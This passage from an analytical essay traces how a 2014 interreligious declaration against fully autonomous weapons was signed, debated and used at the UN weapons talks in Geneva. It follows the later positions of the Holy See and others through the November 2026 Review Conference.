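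The World Council of Churches made a broader appeal for signatures on 2 April 2015, eleven days before the second CCW expert meeting. It asked national and local religious leaders to sign, and reported that "scores" of leaders and organisations already had. Jonathan Frerichs, who ran the council's work on disarmament, said the council wanted church leaders to join because its member churches had "pledged to tell their governments to ban" the weapons. This was a generous description of the churches' commitment. The Busan statement had recommended a ban to governments, but 17 months later the council still had to ask individual church leaders to sign the declaration.

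The number of signatures roughly doubled between November and May. PAX did not publish the dates of individual signatures, so it is not known how many people signed because of the council's appeal. The list begins with patriarchs, archbishops and bishops, more or less by rank, and then becomes less orderly. The last 27 people include no bishop and no head of a religious order. Twelve of them are Americans, many of them local ministers, and four are from Mexico. PAX probably added these names as they came in. They are the kind of people the council was trying to reach, so some may have signed because of its appeal.

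These late signatures did nothing to make the declaration more interreligious. Apart from one Unitarian Universalist, all 27 were Christians.

### Who is missing

The pope, the archbishop of Canterbury and the Orthodox patriarchs of Constantinople and Moscow did not sign. Nor did any national conference of Catholic bishops, leading Sunni Muslim institution, chief rabbinate or large Hindu organisation.

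These absences do not necessarily indicate opposition. The Holy See already supported a ban in 2014, as the campaign recorded in its review of that year, yet Pope Francis's name is not on the declaration. PAX did not publish a list of the people it approached, so a missing name could mean a refusal, an unanswered letter or no invitation. Leaders of very large churches may also prefer to issue their own statements rather than join a list that anyone can sign online.

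The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops had put the 2008 letter on cluster munitions on its website but did not sign the 2014 declaration. Its absence from a 2015 list of signatories did not reliably indicate what it would say later. In June 2026 its International Justice and Peace Committee repeated Pope Leo's call for limits on the use of AI in war, according to Catholic World Report's *U.S. bishops echo Pope Leo’s concern of AI use in war* (2026).

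Few Muslim, Hindu or Jewish organizations signed the declaration, so its supporters cannot claim that these communities agreed with it, although the small number of signatures does not show that they disagreed.

### Religious positions short of a ban

Some religious groups have publicly taken a different position. In April 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission of the Southern Baptist Convention, a large, conservative American denomination, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. According to Christianity Today (2019), about 65 evangelical leaders endorsed it at first, including the convention's president, J. D. Greear. None of the endorsers the magazine names had signed PAX's declaration.

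The Gospel Coalition's *Why Christians Should Lead the Ban on Killer Robots* quotes two sentences from the statement's section on war. The first requires "human oversight or review" whenever AI carries out a lethal act or plays a substantial part in one. This sets a condition for using AI to kill, whereas the declaration rejects any decision to kill by a machine. The condition is also loose, because a review can take place after an attack. A weapon that chose its own targets might meet it if officers examined the results the next day, though the evangelical leaders may have intended something stricter.

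The evangelical statement denies "that human agency or moral culpability in war can be delegated to AI", so people remain to blame whatever the machine does. The declaration treats the accountability gap as a reason for a ban. The two positions are compatible, because the gap is a legal one and the evangelical claim is about morality, but someone who holds the evangelical view may see more need for tougher criminal law than for a ban.

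The Gospel Coalition's article cites both sentences with approval but goes further than either by arguing for a ban. It bases its case on the Christian just war tradition, which forbids deliberate attacks on the innocent. It argues that God gave people the moral sense to recognise a genuine threat, and that software cannot have it. PAX left out this kind of religious reasoning. The article also urges Christians to take the lead instead of relying on secular organisations, but it does not mention that about a hundred Christians had already signed PAX's declaration, which had apparently made little impression on American evangelicals.

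A more recent American appeal uses the declaration's moral language but makes a milder request. In April 2026, 20 religious leaders wrote to the heads of the Senate and House Armed Services Committees that the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine", as Axios (2026) reported. They objected that the Pentagon's rule, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", is vague, and that the defence secretary can change it at any time without asking Congress. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the leaders want clear rules to guarantee human monitoring of autonomous weapons. Monitoring could mean approving each attack or only watching a screen with the power to intervene, but a person would have to approve each attack to keep the decision from being delegated to a machine.

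## How it was used at the UN weapons talks in Geneva

PAX and Pax Christi International presented the declaration on 13 November 2014 at a side event during the annual meeting of CCW members. Side events are briefings that campaigners hold alongside the official sessions. José Henríquez of Pax Christi International spoke on behalf of the religious leaders and gave the religious reasons that the declaration leaves out.

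### The launch

Struyk's *Religious leaders are calling for a ban on killer robots* (2014) includes excerpts from the speech, in which Henríquez drew on three faiths. For Christians, he said, human life is sacred and human dignity is the foundation of a moral society. Buddhists follow a principle of non-harming that is "absolute in regard to killing". In Islam, all life is sacred, but human life has "a special place".

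These reasons are not specific to autonomous weapons, since an absolute rule against killing applies to a soldier with a rifle as much as to a robot. Henríquez's argument against autonomous weapons in particular was that they were another step in a "dehumanizing trend" of killing from a distance and treating targets "as mere objects". He also complained that war was coming to resemble a game. Most of this applies equally to piloted drones, which the declaration does not oppose, so his case connected the three religions only loosely to this ban.

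In its press release of the same day, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots mainly demanded that the talks continue. It introduced the declaration in the sixth paragraph, after quotations from Noel Sharkey and Miriam Struyk.

The delegates also heard about it in their official session. Mary Wareham told them, "Today you received a call to action from more than 70 faith leaders", as the text of Wareham's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement* (2014) records. She mentioned it as one sign of the campaign's growth, together with the Nobel laureates and a Canadian robotics company that had pledged not to help develop the weapons. (The text carries the date 16 November, which was a Sunday, two days after the meeting closed. Wareham was still hoping for "a successful outcome", so she must have spoken before the decision, most likely on the 13th.)

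### The decision to keep talking

On 14 November the CCW's members agreed by consensus to meet again on 13–17 April 2015 (Human Rights Watch 2014). There is no evidence that the declaration influenced them. Human Rights Watch did not mention it when announcing the decision. Struyk welcomed the decision and described the declaration in the same article, but did not claim that one led to the other, although PAX would have benefited from the credit. In the speech that mentioned the faith leaders, Wareham had told delegates that she was already seeing "broad consensus expressed for continuing the talks".

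The new mandate was hardly more ambitious than the previous one. Wareham had wanted more time and a more formal process. Members allowed up to five days instead of four, but the meeting stayed informal and its subject was still "questions related to emerging technologies". Struyk argued that the CCW's purpose meant delegates would have to discuss a ban, but the mandate only permitted that discussion.

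### The meeting of April 2015

PAX urged a ban in the opening debate on 13 April, as did the five other founding members of the campaign that spoke. The next day the campaign held a side event on why autonomous weapons are ethically unacceptable, an obvious occasion to present the declaration again. Wareham names three of the speakers at the campaign's side events that week, none of them a religious leader: the Nobel laureate Jody Williams, a robotics executive, and a co-founder of the Open Roboethics initiative, which surveys public opinion on robots.

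Her report on the meeting also leaves the declaration out of its list of campaign activities. The list is incomplete, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the campaign had stopped using the declaration. It also omits PAX's speech, which the report records in its account of the opening debate. An annex on press coverage links to the World Council of Churches' article about religious leaders urging a ban, and credits the council, among others, with helping to generate interest in the meeting. The declaration therefore probably did more to publicise the meeting than to shape the discussion there.

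The council's own speaker told the session on international security that the meeting had heard very little from states that could never acquire such weapons and would be "on the receiving end".

Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan supported a pre-emptive ban at the end of 2014. Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them during the April meeting, bringing the total to eight. Ghana appealed to human dignity and the "basic sanctity of humanity", and Bolivia objected to delegating decisions about the right to life. Both statements were close to the declaration's language, but in Wareham's account neither cited it, and human rights lawyers had made similar points to the delegates that week.

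Ireland noted that almost every delegation that spoke had rejected removing human control from decisions over life and death. Canada, France, Japan and Britain all said they had no plans to acquire fully autonomous weapons, but none supported a ban or any other new law. Such governments already accepted much of the declaration's moral case but disagreed about whether a treaty was the right response, a question on which religious leaders had less to offer. India suggested that the talks might no longer need outside experts and should concentrate on finding "common ground inside".

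### Signatures as evidence of public conscience

The Martens Clause gives an appeal like the declaration a possible legal use. Under its 1977 version, civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers keep the protection of international law derived from custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". If public conscience carries legal weight, evidence of what people find intolerable might also carry some.

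The clause began as a compromise at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The great powers wanted a treaty setting out the rights and duties of occupying armies, while smaller states thought the proposed rules gave civilians too little protection. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, broke the deadlock by proposing general principles to cover whatever the treaty left out.

Lawyers still disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018) sets out three readings: the clause restates customary law, it is a separate source of law, or it only helps to interpret other rules. On the second reading, enough evidence of public conscience might make a weapon unlawful without a new treaty. Human Rights Watch does not choose between the readings, but argues that at a minimum the clause provides a moral standard for judging new weapons. Russia had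 taken a stronger position in April 2015, calling the clause "an integral part of customary international law".

Human Rights Watch argues that the Martens Clause applies to fully autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with them. It defines public conscience as shared moral guidelines, and looks for evidence of them in the opinions of governments and the public. For public opinion, it draws on surveys and statements by experts, including experts on religion. It therefore counts the declaration's signatures as evidence of public conscience. It also reads the declaration's phrase "an affront to human dignity" as a concern about the principles of humanity.

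The first step is open to dispute. Britain and others held that the existing law of war already governed these weapons, and a government with this view can deny that there is a gap for the clause to fill.

The signatures are also doubtful evidence, because the signatories chose themselves and no one recorded how many people declined to sign or never heard of the declaration. Desmond Tutu also signed the Nobel laureates' statement, so the two lists are not entirely independent.

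Human Rights Watch partly answers this by explaining why surveys are not enough. The wording of a question can influence the answers, and people may respond without thinking about morality. Experts have often "deliberated at length", so in its view their statements reflect conscience better than surveys do. It also cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who takes conscience to mean feeling bound by a particular moral duty, which counting opinions would not capture.

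This is a fair defence of taking religious leaders seriously, but it makes the number of signatures less important. If their views matter because they have thought carefully, one well-argued statement could be worth more than 70 names under a text that PAX had written. A properly sampled survey is better evidence of how widely people share a view. The list also doesn't show how long anyone deliberated before signing.

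Surveys gave the movement behind the declaration better evidence of public opinion than its own list of signatories, because they can also show disagreement. In 2017 the polling company Ipsos asked 11,500 people in 25 countries about autonomous weapons, and 56% opposed using them. But 60% in India were in favour, as were 47% in China and 34% in the United States. Human Rights Watch also cites a July 2018 Belgian survey, taken from the website of Pax Christi's Flemish branch, in which 60% wanted their country to support a ban.

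### The Holy See

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, belongs to the CCW as a state. Its diplomats can speak in any official session, submit working papers and, in principle, block a decision. On the day of the launch, its representative, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, asked members to renew the mandate on autonomous weapons. Tomasi's *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties* (2014) does not mention the declaration, but it does ask the CCW to discuss armed drones.

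At the April 2015 meeting, the chair of the ethics session invited the Holy See to speak before the expert panel began. Its delegation read from a ten-page paper and warned that the weapons would weaken responsibility, dehumanise war and remove it from political control. It concluded that these risks were "important enough that we envisage their prohibition". PAX's one-page text had no comparable place on the programme.

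The Holy See kept making its case as the talks became more formal. CCW members held a third informal meeting in 2016 and moved the discussions to a Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. In December 2021, at the treaty's Sixth Review Conference, the Holy See again backed an international agreement. Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021) attributed the slow progress to resistance from the United States, Britain and Russia, among others. After a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024, the Holy See described growing public awareness as an "ever-growing 'conscience publique'" that governments could not ignore. The French phrase echoes the Martens Clause, and a member state was now making much the same argument that Human Rights Watch had based on the declaration's signatures.

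In May 2025 the Holy See (2025) supported a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV wrote that the decision to use lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" (Human Rights Watch, *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War*, 2026). On 30 October he wrote on X that artificial intelligence "must be 'disarmed'" (Silverman, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, 2026). He urged the states due to meet in Geneva to take concrete measures to ban the weapons (ABC Color, *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas*, 2026).

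The Holy See followed this with a position paper dated 19 November, the fourth day of the Seventh Review Conference. It argued that machines "can make only calculations", whereas moral judgment requires conscience and the ability to recognise others as people. Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) adds that the Holy See wanted a binding agreement and, until there was one, a moratorium on developing the weapons.

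The pope reaches a far larger audience than PAX could, and his diplomats take part in the talks. But PAX had invited every faith, and the Holy See speaks only for the Catholic Church.

### Later appeals by religious groups

Other religious groups kept making joint appeals. In 2021 they published a "Plea for Preserving Our Shared Humanity", and in May 2023 fifteen organisations issued another statement. An interfaith dialogue followed in Geneva in August 2024.

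The 2023 statement came from organisations, so it avoided the doubt over whether individual signatories spoke for their churches. However, 15 names sound less impressive than 70 in a speech to diplomats.

In 2026 some religious bodies turned to the wider military use of AI. Ecumenical News' *World churches body signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* reported in June that the World Council of Churches had joined a call for companies and states to halt the use of AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The demand is broader than PAX's in 2014, since it would presumably cover software that proposes targets for a person to approve. The statement was also part of a general campaign rather than an interfaith text. The American religious leaders' letter to Congress that April had been more cautious.

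### From a full ban to a partial one

The declaration called for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, and in August 2018 Human Rights Watch still argued that regulation short of a ban would not be enough. It said that if states only limited where armies could use the weapons, for example, the weapons could still spread to others with "little regard for humane treatment".

Others now want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their call from three years earlier for "specific prohibitions and restrictions". According to Silverman, they saw the moral red line as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". The Holy See's November paper likewise asked states to ban weapons that choose people as targets, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra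 prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). That is narrower than the general prohibition it supported in 2025.

A partial ban fits the declaration's moral argument quite well, since a machine that shoots down an unmanned drone does not seem to offend anyone's dignity. The difficulty is with targets that have people inside them. A weapon programmed to find tanks would kill their crews without targeting any person, so a rule limited to targeting people could allow many of the deaths that the signatories objected to.

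The change is also practical, because governments that own these weapons are more likely to accept limits than to give them all up. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes the weapons as "already a reality".

Supporters now count states differently as well.

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | 5 | A pre-emptive ban |
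| April 2015 | 8 | A pre-emptive ban |
| April 2018 | 26 | A pre-emptive ban |
| November 2026 | 98 | A legally binding instrument |

The 2018 figure comes from Human Rights Watch and includes China, which wanted to ban only the use of the weapons. The last figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A binding instrument need not ban all the weapons or even most of them, so the table does not show support for a ban rising from five states to 98. Human Rights Watch had already counted more than 100 states in favour of such an instrument in 2018, but that total included every member of the Non-Aligned Movement, which had issued a joint statement.

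Wareham argued in 2015 that a legal requirement for meaningful human control would have the same effect as a ban, because it would rule out the same weapons. If she was right, the campaign has given up less than the table suggests. But governments could still dispute how much control is enough. France had already called meaningful human control "too vague", and the United States preferred the wording of the Pentagon's rule.

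### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its report on 4 September 2026, leaving the next step to the Review Conference of 16–20 November. According to Travers's *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (2026), states would discuss there what could form the basis of a future instrument. The ICRC (2026) had asked them to strengthen the group's draft, known as the rolling text, and to use the conference to open negotiations on a new protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations.

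ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that, after talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules. Nearly 100 countries had wanted negotiations on a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), but the United States was among those that opposed a specific mandate. Activists also blamed Russia, which had praised the Martens Clause in 2015.

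Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the proceedings, called it a significant step forward because members had agreed to begin drafting an instrument. Both descriptions are fair. In November 2014 governments had agreed only to discuss questions about the technology. Twelve years later they agreed to work on a text, but they still have not decided whether it will be binding.

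The ministry described its purpose as "regulating the use" of the weapons. The religious leaders had asked for a ban that also covered development and production.
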